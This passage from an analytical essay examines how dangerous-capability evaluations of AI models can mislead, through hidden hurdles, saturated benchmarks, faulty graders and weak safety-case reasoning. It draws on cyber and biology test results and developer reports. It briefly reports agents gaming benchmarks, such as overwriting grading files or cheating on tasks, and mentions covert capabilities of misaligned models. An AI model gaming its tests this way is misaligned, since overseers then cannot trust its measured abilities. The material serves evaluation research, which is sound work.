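Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and measured how each model's success changed as each demand rose, which gave each model ability levels on the same scales. In their illustration, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the question demands level 4.

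An evaluator could use such profiles to look for hurdles. If a model's reasoning is at level 4 and a question needs only level 3, a failure probably has some other cause. The three extraneous scales cover some of the possibilities:

- Atypicality measures how unusual a question is. A model may answer a common question from memory, so its score can overstate its ability.
- Volume measures how much a question packs in. An exercise of ten simple additions, all of which must be right, is harder than a single addition but needs no better arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues point out that this leads to underestimates of ability.
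- Unguessability runs from 0, for a question that gives away its answer, to 100, for a good open question. Multiple-choice questions fall in between.

The number of answers a test requires is the most relevant source of difficulty when evaluators argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The virology exam that gave credit only for a perfect set of answers illustrates the problem. Making answers hard to guess is less of a concern, since an attacker usually has to find an answer without a list of options anyway.

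Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of systems that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. The researchers expect the three extraneous scales to account for an important part of this predictive power. If so, a model's success on ordinary benchmarks depends significantly on features unrelated to the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

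Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a test is fair. The rubrics rate only the question, so they can't detect a broken tool, a short time limit or a grader that rejects correct answers. If every question that demands advanced reasoning also has a faulty grader, the system will learn to predict failure on such questions, and the model's reasoning will appear weak.

### Odd patterns in the scores

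Evaluators can spot some warning signs with only a rough ranking of tasks by difficulty. One sign is that a model fails easy tasks and passes harder ones. In the first edition of its system card, OpenAI reported that the final o1-preview solved 43% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at university level and 7.3% at professional level, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI explained that the professional set was larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen.

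In December 2024, OpenAI published new results for o1-preview using an updated method. The model now solved 50%, 25% and 16% of the challenges at successively higher levels. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed, but unless it had switched to easier challenges, the earlier score of zero at university level was at least partly due to the test. The full o1 scored only 13% at that level, and OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. An attacker could reword the instructions, so part of the gap between the two models may also come from extraneous difficulty.

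Another warning sign is a success rate that doesn't fall smoothly with difficulty. METR expects a model to pass nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, with a gradual decline in between. If a model has a 60% chance of clearing some hurdle on every task, its success rate will level off at about 60%, however easy the tasks become. Evaluators can therefore measure $h$ by adding a few trivial tasks that use the same tools, answer format and grader as the real ones. The model should have no trouble with the content, so its pass rate will be a good estimate of $h$.

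This doesn't work for hurdles that affect only long or difficult tasks. Under a tight token limit, a model may pass every short task and fail every long one, so its results will decline just as smoothly as if it lacked the skill for long tasks.

Large differences between runs of the same task are also suspicious. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The software may be crashing in some runs, the instructions may have two reasonable readings, or a lucky guess may be enough for a high score.

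A few surprising failures will occur by chance. If a model should pass a task half the time, it will fail five times in a row about 3% of the time, so this will happen on about three out of 100 such tasks. If it should pass 80% of the time, five straight failures will happen only about once in 3,000 cases. Evaluators can't distinguish bad luck from a hurdle if they run each task only once. An odd pattern of failures doesn't prove that there is a hurdle either, because tasks that people find easy may be hard for a model, but it is a good reason to read the transcripts of those tasks first.

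Comparing models can also help. If stronger models fail a task more often than weaker ones, the answer key may be wrong, because a wrong key marks correct answers as failures. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matches the best real agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Other agents had therefore passed many of the tasks that this model failed, so those tasks must have been possible, except where an agent had cheated.

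### Hurdles that nobody thinks to vary

All of these checks can miss a hurdle that affects every run if nobody suspects it. In Meta's original test of software exploitation, for example, the transcripts would have shown a wrong answer but no sign that the model needed a chance to reason, and the scores showed little pattern because most were zero. An ablation would have revealed the problem only if someone had thought to let the models reason and use tools.

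Evaluators can catch some unsuspected hurdles by giving the model the complete solution. If the model still fails, the problem is probably in the answer format, the grader or the test environment. But this control can't detect hurdles that make the solution harder to find. For example, a model with the solution in its prompt could have passed Meta's test by copying it into the answer field, without reasoning, tools or feedback.

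A model's developer may know about hurdles that outside evaluators would miss. When METR tested o1, it lacked information about the model's tool formats. Before publishing its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained an assurance that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify the assurance, which could cover only what OpenAI already knew.

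METR also recommends that a second team try to beat the first team's score. If the first team has missed something, the second should ideally be able to do this without much difficulty. A new team may question conditions that the first took for granted, but it will overlook the same hurdle if it uses the same scaffold and assumptions. Evaluators can later compare their estimate with what users get the model to do, which may expose a hurdle that nobody suspected, but by then the developer will usually have released the model.

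## Can a proxy be made too easy?

Evaluators who keep removing difficulties from a test will eventually remove some that attackers also face. Someone who breaks into a company has to find the weak point in a large network, make sense of badly organised files and recover from mistakes. If a proxy leaves all this out, a model may pass it and still be unable to do the threat task.

In the first level of CyberGym, a benchmark of software flaws, the agent receives the relevant source code and information about the vulnerable part of the program. As depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* points out, this task covers only part of a security team's work. A failure with this much help would still be reassuring, but an agent that passes has shown only that it can trigger a flaw somebody has pointed to, and it may not be able to find one itself.

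The same asymmetry applies to every strictly easier proxy. A model that passes the proxy may still fall short wherever the threat task demands more.

AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks) leave out less of a real attack than hacking challenges do, because the model has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns that the ranges it used in April 2026 had no security team or defensive software, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

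### When models pass the easy tests

An easy test can rule out danger only for models that fail it. A pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer then needs another argument for safety, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the maximum, but a rule-out test can lose its value well before then.

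This had happened to the main biology tests by 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, the virology exam on which experts average 22%. It also scored 81% and 87% on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers scores above 80% notable. The company now treats its leading models as if they could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

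In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. That is a reasonable reading of a pass on an easy test, but it leaves Anthropic without a failed test to cite as evidence of safety.

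Public hacking tests have lost their value too. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the security company Armadin built agents that surpassed every public benchmark in only four weeks, and by late 2025 it considered the benchmarks useless. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* supports the claim. It describes hacking challenges that novices and technical users found very difficult, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. People without any expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. Some of the earlier difficulty may have come from using chatbots rather than agents.

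AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed the institute's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. AISI kept the limit and a simple scaffold so that it could still compare models over time, but acknowledged that this understated the models' abilities.

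Near-saturated tests can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which made Mythos Preview's much greater skill at developing exploits hard to see. A benchmark can be saturated below 100%, as depthfirst says of CyberGym. Faulty tasks can cap the score, as they may have done on SWE-bench Verified.

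### Righetti's case for harder tests

Righetti (2024) anticipated this problem in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. He described how biology tests had progressed from recalling facts to answering questions that a web search can't settle, then to troubleshooting laboratory protocols. At each step, people took a failure as reassurance, but if a model passed, sceptics could say that the test was still much easier than making a weapon. He worried that models might soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a costly response, such as pausing development.

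He proposed working backwards from a test that would convince them. In his hypothetical gold standard, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each gets $50,000, access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage, and perhaps three months. They have to find and adapt the protocol, buy the equipment, get past any customer checks and learn the practical skills by themselves. If the group with AI succeeded far more often, few experts could dismiss the result.

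Righetti's argument for harder tests is sound, but he was too quick to accept that a model that fails is "probably safe". His example of a reassuring failure was a set of troubleshooting questions from the company FutureHouse, which models answered much less well than PhD-level researchers. But the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't, as he mentions in a footnote. The result was also soon out of date. Transformer reports that FutureHouse's benchmark came out in July 2024 and that by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by experts with internet access.

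The gold standard would also contain extraneous difficulty. An attacker might have more than three months, or a partner. A commenter on Righetti's essay, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, suggested that an attacker could pay someone to teach the basic skills under the pretence of a job-training course. Requiring participants to do everything themselves makes a success more alarming, but it also makes a failure weaker evidence that an attacker with help would fail.

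Hard tests tend to have this problem because they have more parts, and any part can stop a model before it reaches the skill that matters. AISI built a range called Cooling Tower around operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April 2026 because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Soon afterwards, a newer version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts.

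Something similar may have happened in a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report from the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also said that teams had significant practical problems, some of which may have come from its products and tools rather than the model's abilities. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold, but asks what score would have shown that it had. Unless a developer sets that score in advance, it can explain away a high score on a hard test as easily as on an easy one.

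### Undeserved passes

A pass is a reason for alarm only if the model did what the test was meant to require. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two kinds of validity. A test has task validity if an agent can complete the task when, and only when, it has the target skill. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate this condition. A test has outcome validity if its grading correctly shows whether the agent completed the task.

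Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported their results. The researchers also used it to correct CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. Some of the faults they describe raised scores, and one lowered them:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
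| τ-bench Airline | An agent that does nothing passes every task that is meant to be impossible | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files used for grading | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The grader checks too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
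| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The OSWorld fault is dangerous for an inability argument because it makes a capable agent look incapable. A lenient grader does less harm to such an argument, since a model that fails even with lenient grading would also fail with strict grading. Overestimates matter more when a pass is supposed to raise an alarm. A model could pass tests in CVE-Bench without carrying out the intended attack, and the same was true of Meta's memory corruption tests, which had an unintended easy solution.

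Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel out in an average score. SWE-bench Verified rejects some valid fixes, but Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents could pass 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct fix. The average score can therefore look plausible even if some individual verdicts are wrong.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues treat a failure to follow a stated format as a true failure. This rule suits products whose users specify answer formats, but it would be a mistake in a rule-out test.

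Automatic tests may check only part of the work, even when their verdict is correct. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none that the projects could have used as they were. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, most had problems with documentation or formatting, and one had got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

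Whether the automatic grading was too easy depends on the threat. Malicious code doesn't need documentation, so an attacker might be satisfied with three of the four passing submissions, and METR's full standard would add extraneous difficulty. If the worry is that a model could take over software work inside an AI company, the automatic tests leave out too much, because that work includes writing code that other people can maintain. METR also notes that both projects have unusually high standards and that it used a basic scaffold, so the result isn't an upper bound on what the model could do.

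### An easy test and a hard test

Since no single test is good at both ruling out a dangerous capability and confirming one, evaluators can use two. In the easy test, they remove every obstacle they can find and give the model generous help, so a failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability. The hard test is as realistic as safety allows, and a model that passes it probably has the capability. Evaluators should decide what score counts as a pass before running either test.

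In an invented example, evaluators start at 50% that a model is capable of some attack. A capable model passes the easy test 95% of the time and the hard one 40% of the time, because the hard test contains some hurdles. An incapable model passes the easy test 60% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time, through a shortcut. If the two results are independent for a given model, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

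| Easy test | Hard test | Chance that the model is capable | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 7% | Fairly reassuring |
| Pass | Pass | 98% | Treat the model as dangerous |
| Pass | Fail | 49% | Still unknown |
| Fail | Pass | 83% | Look for a fault, and treat the model as dangerous meanwhile |

When a model fails both tests, nearly all the reassurance comes from the easy one. Failing the easy test alone would lower the probability to 11%, and failing the hard test as well lowers it only to 7%. If a model fails the easy test but passes the hard one, either the easy test contains a hurdle that the evaluators missed or the hard test has a shortcut, and the transcripts will often show which.

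A model that passes both tests is a serious concern, but evaluators still have to check what the hard test required. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and AISI did not plant a route into it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. But a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The result is strong evidence that the model can attack a fairly secure network that nobody is monitoring, but how it would do against active defenders is still unknown.

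Results are hardest to interpret when a model passes the easy test and fails the hard one. In the example, the evaluators learn almost nothing new. The model may lack something that the real task requires, such as the judgement to choose between several plausible plans, or a hurdle in the hard test may have stopped it. The result also doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding. Evaluators can find out more by removing suspected hurdles from the hard test or by adding tests of intermediate difficulty.

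Developers may dismiss the pass because the test was easy and cite the failure as evidence of safety. Their argument would then rest entirely on the failed test, which is more likely to contain extraneous difficulty.

### How much a margin of safety can absorb

A developer has a margin of safety if the model fails a version of the task that is much easier than the real one. The margin can make up for some unnoticed hurdles, particularly limits on time or tokens. A model that fails to finish AISI's 32-step attack, The Last Ones, with 10 million tokens may have run out of tokens. If it can't get through the first two steps with the same budget, the token limit is a much less likely explanation. Similarly, five minutes may be too short for the translator to finish a newspaper paragraph but long enough for a short sentence.

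A margin also helps with hurdles that block some attempts at random. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed at a realistic version of the task half the time and at a much easier version every time. If an unnoticed hurdle blocks 80% of its otherwise successful attempts at either version, the model would pass the realistic version 10% of the time and the easier version 20% of the time. Its chance of failing 20 attempts in a row would be about 12% on the realistic version but only about 1% on the easier one.

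A margin doesn't help if every version has a hurdle that makes success impossible. If the grader rejects all answers, the model will fail even the easiest version, and the developer will see a very large margin when there may be none. Trivial tasks, like those evaluators can use to measure $h$, would expose such a hurdle.

A margin also depends on the assumption that abilities will appear in order. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a common premise of safety cases, that evaluators will see precursor abilities before a model becomes dangerous. They may not see any if they score a hard test only as pass or fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

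## How do developers and regulators account for such hurdles?

By late 2026, Anthropic's models failed few biology tests that the company could cite as evidence of safety. Its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report published with a new model) covers five automated biology tests. Anthropic set a level of notable capability for each, and the model reached it on four. It fell short on the fifth, which tested whether it could design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene-synthesis companies. To reach even the lower level of concern, a model had to meet five criteria for all ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met them for only one.

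Anthropic gives this failure little weight. It warns that the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and accept some unworkable designs, and it plans to drop the test. This is the right way to treat a low score from a grader that may be unreliable, and few developers have done it so openly.

### What Anthropic's remaining claim rests on

Anthropic now relies on safeguards, rather than the model's inability, to stop people from using the model to make known weapons. It still claims that the model falls below a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Two of the automated tests bear on this threshold. In one, the model designs RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, and in the other it predicts which altered virus shells will assemble. Anthropic calls success on each test a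 "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the relevant design skills. Failure on either would therefore have been reassuring, but the model did well on both, so Anthropic had to rely on the judgement of people who had worked with the model.

Those judgements varied a lot. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, it is unclear whether the zero reflects the model, the scenario or the way that chemist used the model. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers. A well-funded weapons team could practise for months, so some of this difficulty is extraneous.

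Anthropic considered whether better tools would change the result. It reports that better prompts and supporting software partly fixed the model's weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is the right kind of check, though the card gives no figures for it. The testers mostly used an earlier version of the model, trained without the usual refusals, which Anthropic suspects had worse judgement than the released one. Removing the refusals may therefore have introduced another hurdle. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

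The budgets were fairly small. On the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a GPU and one million tokens for each of eight attempts, while human participants were told to take no more than two or three hours. Similar time limits make the comparison fair, but a weapons team wouldn't have to observe them. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens from the next version cost at most $40. In a second condition, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and its results improved on every measure. The first condition therefore understated what the model could do with more support, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the reports rather than the larger budget.

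Anthropic has stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It now asks whether the model could replace its researchers and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The numerical threshold lets outsiders dispute Anthropic's answer. In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion on AI research and cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. He also complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes".

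This partly reflects a policy change. According to *Section 2* of an online guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a test rules a threshold in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. That makes sense when models pass most of the tests, but it makes it harder to tell which failures the conclusion depends on.

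### An explicit rule-out argument

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* quotes an unusually clear example of the older reasoning from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4. In "pwn" challenges, the model has to exploit a flaw in a running program. Anthropic called these challenges "effective rule-out evaluations for assessing risk" because it considered models without these skills unlikely to attack on their own or give experts meaningful help. It added that real systems usually run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts to break in.

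Anthropic named three ways in which a real attack is harder than the test, which is more than most reports do. But to show that the test is strictly easier, it would also have had to show that the test adds no difficulties of its own, such as a tight token limit or an awkward set of tools. Anthropic also treated consistent success as the minimum for meaningful help, but a model that solved these challenges one time in twenty could still be useful to an attacker who can retry.

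### Which of Stein-Perlman's complaints still hold?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that companies published strong results and then called their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3. It said the first was nearly saturated, and o3 matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 fell short of its "high" risk threshold, and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. On one group of three hacking tests, Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

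He also thought that companies were getting too little performance out of their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older version. The two organisations' methods produced a gap ten times as large as the gap between the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted to know why.

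In another of his examples, Anthropic said in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that a set of biology questions was saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". For Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold on the same questions and didn't mention the earlier statement.

The Mythos 5.1 card addresses some of these complaints and is a clear improvement. It gives a reason for each automated test and a score that would count as notable, states budgets and attempts for the two newest tests, and identifies the test Anthropic no longer trusts. It also lists the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2. But it doesn't say what expert ratings would have put the model above that threshold, so the central complaint still applies to its most important claim. The biology section also omits a count of spurious failures, which METR's review procedure would require.

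One commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay defended companies' very high thresholds as reasonable because current tests, unlike real work, don't require a model to remember and learn over long periods. That is a fair reason to give less weight to a pass, but it doesn't make a failure any more informative. A company that holds this view could state it in its report.

### What published reports leave out

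Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the same three companies' reports more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that they had all helped to write. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests against it, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

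Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. The most notable gaps were example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Readers most need these items to spot a hurdle, because an example question may reveal an odd format and the details of elicitation may reveal a missing tool.

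Reed and colleagues suggest that the gaps may exist because companies fear that published examples will help attackers or leak into training data, and because their elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. They recommend publishing one redacted question per test and letting an independent party check the confidential details. They also note that OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds in advance, so it could publish them.

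Two of their examples show how much the omissions can matter. When they added experts' scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. The comparison on the virology exam favors the model, though, because the experts had to find every correct statement and the model had to pick only one. In the other example, OpenAI also used the single-answer version of this exam, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. On the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format is better for ruling out a capability, but it may have hidden the improvement from o1 to o3.

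A developer could meet every item on the STREAM checklist and still overlook extraneous difficulty. The checklist covers which threat a test is relevant to, what results would rule a capability out, and whether the developer tried other testing conditions, but not whether the test requires anything that the threat doesn't. Adding that question would create very little extra work for developers.

Reports on other risks have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they described their methods and context. Twelve mentioned the assumptions behind the evaluation and seven mentioned the evaluators' access and resources, such as time and computing power. None covered either topic comprehensively. The scores measure only disclosure, so some of the undisclosed work may have been good.

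### Recording the problem in a safety case

A safety case can address a possible hurdle by listing it as a defeater, a reason why a claim might fail. Defeaters are central to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases that includes a systematic search for them. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an argument that a model could not assist cyberattacks. They compare the process to a trial in which the developer argues for safety, as a defence lawyer would, and others argue against it, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it.

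Here is an invented entry for a test of hacking skill:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Even without safeguards, the model cannot exploit memory flaws in small programs for a criminal group with two programmers. |
| Evidence | The model failed all 20 attempts at each of 30 challenges, with 50 million tokens per attempt. |
| Assumption | The challenges demand nothing that the group would not face. |
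| Defeater | The model failed because of a demand absent from the threat task. |

The defeater is too broad to investigate as it stands, so the developer should divide it into particular suspicions and say what would answer each one:

| Suspected cause of failure | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Answer format or grader | The model passes 60 out of 60 trivial tasks with the same format and grader, and the grader accepts several different working exploits. |
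| Token limit | Scores do not rise between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and few failed runs end at the limit. |
| Unsuitable tools | The model also fails in a second scaffold that suits it well. |
| Missing context | The model fails even with the manuals and a hint that names the faulty function. |
| Something nobody has suspected | Nearly all of a group of working exploit developers pass under the same conditions, and an outside team cannot raise the model's score. |

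Sixty straight passes on the trivial tasks would show, with 95% confidence, that formatting and grading problems cause the model to fail at most 5% of the time. The other rows need more judgement because, for instance, a second scaffold may share a fault with the first.

Under the rules Barrett and colleagues describe, a claim with a defeater (a reason to doubt it) counts as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater. Every claim that depends on it also counts as unsupported, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If evaluators find a hurdle, the claim in this example is still unsupported rather than false, because a faulty test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. If the model then passes a repaired test, the claim is false.

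Nobody can completely refute the last row, since there could always be another hurdle. *Assurance 2.0* therefore lets a developer record a residual doubt, provided that someone assesses the risk and explicitly accepts it. But Barrett and colleagues found no instructions in it for assessing that risk. One simple approach is to add up the doubts. Suppose the developer puts the chance that each cause explains the failures at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 10%, from the top row to the bottom. The total is 25%, so the developer can be at least 75% confident that none of them explains the failures. This holds even if the causes are related, as they often are when every test runs on the same software. Multiplying the separate confidences gives 77%, but this figure is valid only if the causes are independent.

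The individual percentages are the weak point. Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain such figures by having 50 copies of a small OpenAI model estimate probabilities, then estimate again after receiving a summary of one another's answers. The result for the defeater "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" was 66%, and it varied little across repeat runs. That consistency shows only that copies of one model tend to agree. None of the eight defeaters they examined was about a test demanding something that the threat task doesn't, although the one about biased tasks comes close.

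A developer who can't refute a defeater can also make a weaker claim, for instance that an exploit costs more than a certain sum.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already has part of this structure. Its argument about misaligned models consists of numbered claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation listed is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. An entry like the one above would also include the evidence that could settle whether they are.

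### What official rules and guidance ask for

Official documents address extraneous difficulty mostly by implication. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, and to ensure that their evaluations are valid both within the test setting and outside it. The first provision should cover a low token limit or a poor scaffold. The second should cover a test that capable models fail for irrelevant reasons, but companies have to infer that themselves.

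The EU's AI Act is more explicit about measurement in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point to a provision on the assumptions developers make about what their data measure and represent. The provision does not cover tests of hacking or virology.

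Of the U.S. guidance that Mukundan and colleagues describe, the playbook accompanying the risk management framework of NIST, the federal standards institute, comes closest to addressing such hurdles. It distinguishes several kinds of validity, including construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. A test with a large extraneous hurdle lacks construct validity, so the playbook covers the problem in principle. It also recommends documenting assumptions and consulting experts in the field. But the playbook is voluntary, as are the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's template for inability arguments is also an aid for developers, not a legal requirement.

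Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, standards and companies' own policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation rigorously. A company can therefore follow such a framework and report that a model failed a test without saying what the test required.

### A duty to declare assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter rule, under which developers who rely on evaluations would have to publish and justify each assumption behind them. Outside experts would review the justifications. Companies could withhold details that would alert attackers to new methods. For tests of existing models, the paper lists three main assumptions: that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a system which fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one, and that elicitation was adequate.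 Seven more apply to forecasts about future models.

Extraneous difficulty would come under the second assumption, although Barnett and Thiergart discuss only systems that find another route to the harm. Under their proposal, a developer would have to state the assumption, and a reviewer could ask for evidence like that in the second table above.

The main objection to the proposal in "Declare and Justify" is that, applied literally, it would stop most work on leading models, whatever the tests showed. The paper argues that regulators should halt development if the assumptions behind the tests are inadequately justified, and that for high-risk systems the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". Yet it concedes that many of them would be hard to justify. Developers with enough expertise might be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, but for AI systems acting on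 their own, the paper finds it unclear how anyone could justify the assumptions about proxy tasks or elicitation. It considers several of the assumptions about future models impossible to justify at present. Someone who favours a pause may welcome a halt to most work, but that is a much bigger step than requiring transparency, and it needs its own defence.

A less sweeping version would keep the duty to declare but change the penalty. A developer that can't justify assuming its proxy is easier than the threat could not cite the model's failure on the test as evidence of safety, and would have to rely on safeguards or some other argument. Barnett and Thiergart support this much, saying that evaluations should not be used to argue for safety without such justifications. Anthropic's approach to known biological weapons shows that a company can work this way, since it applies safeguards without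 claiming to be certain that the model is dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues cite experts who worry that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation. A company could declare in one sentence that its test contains no extraneous difficulty, and reviewers would need the transcripts, and preferably access to the model, to check this.
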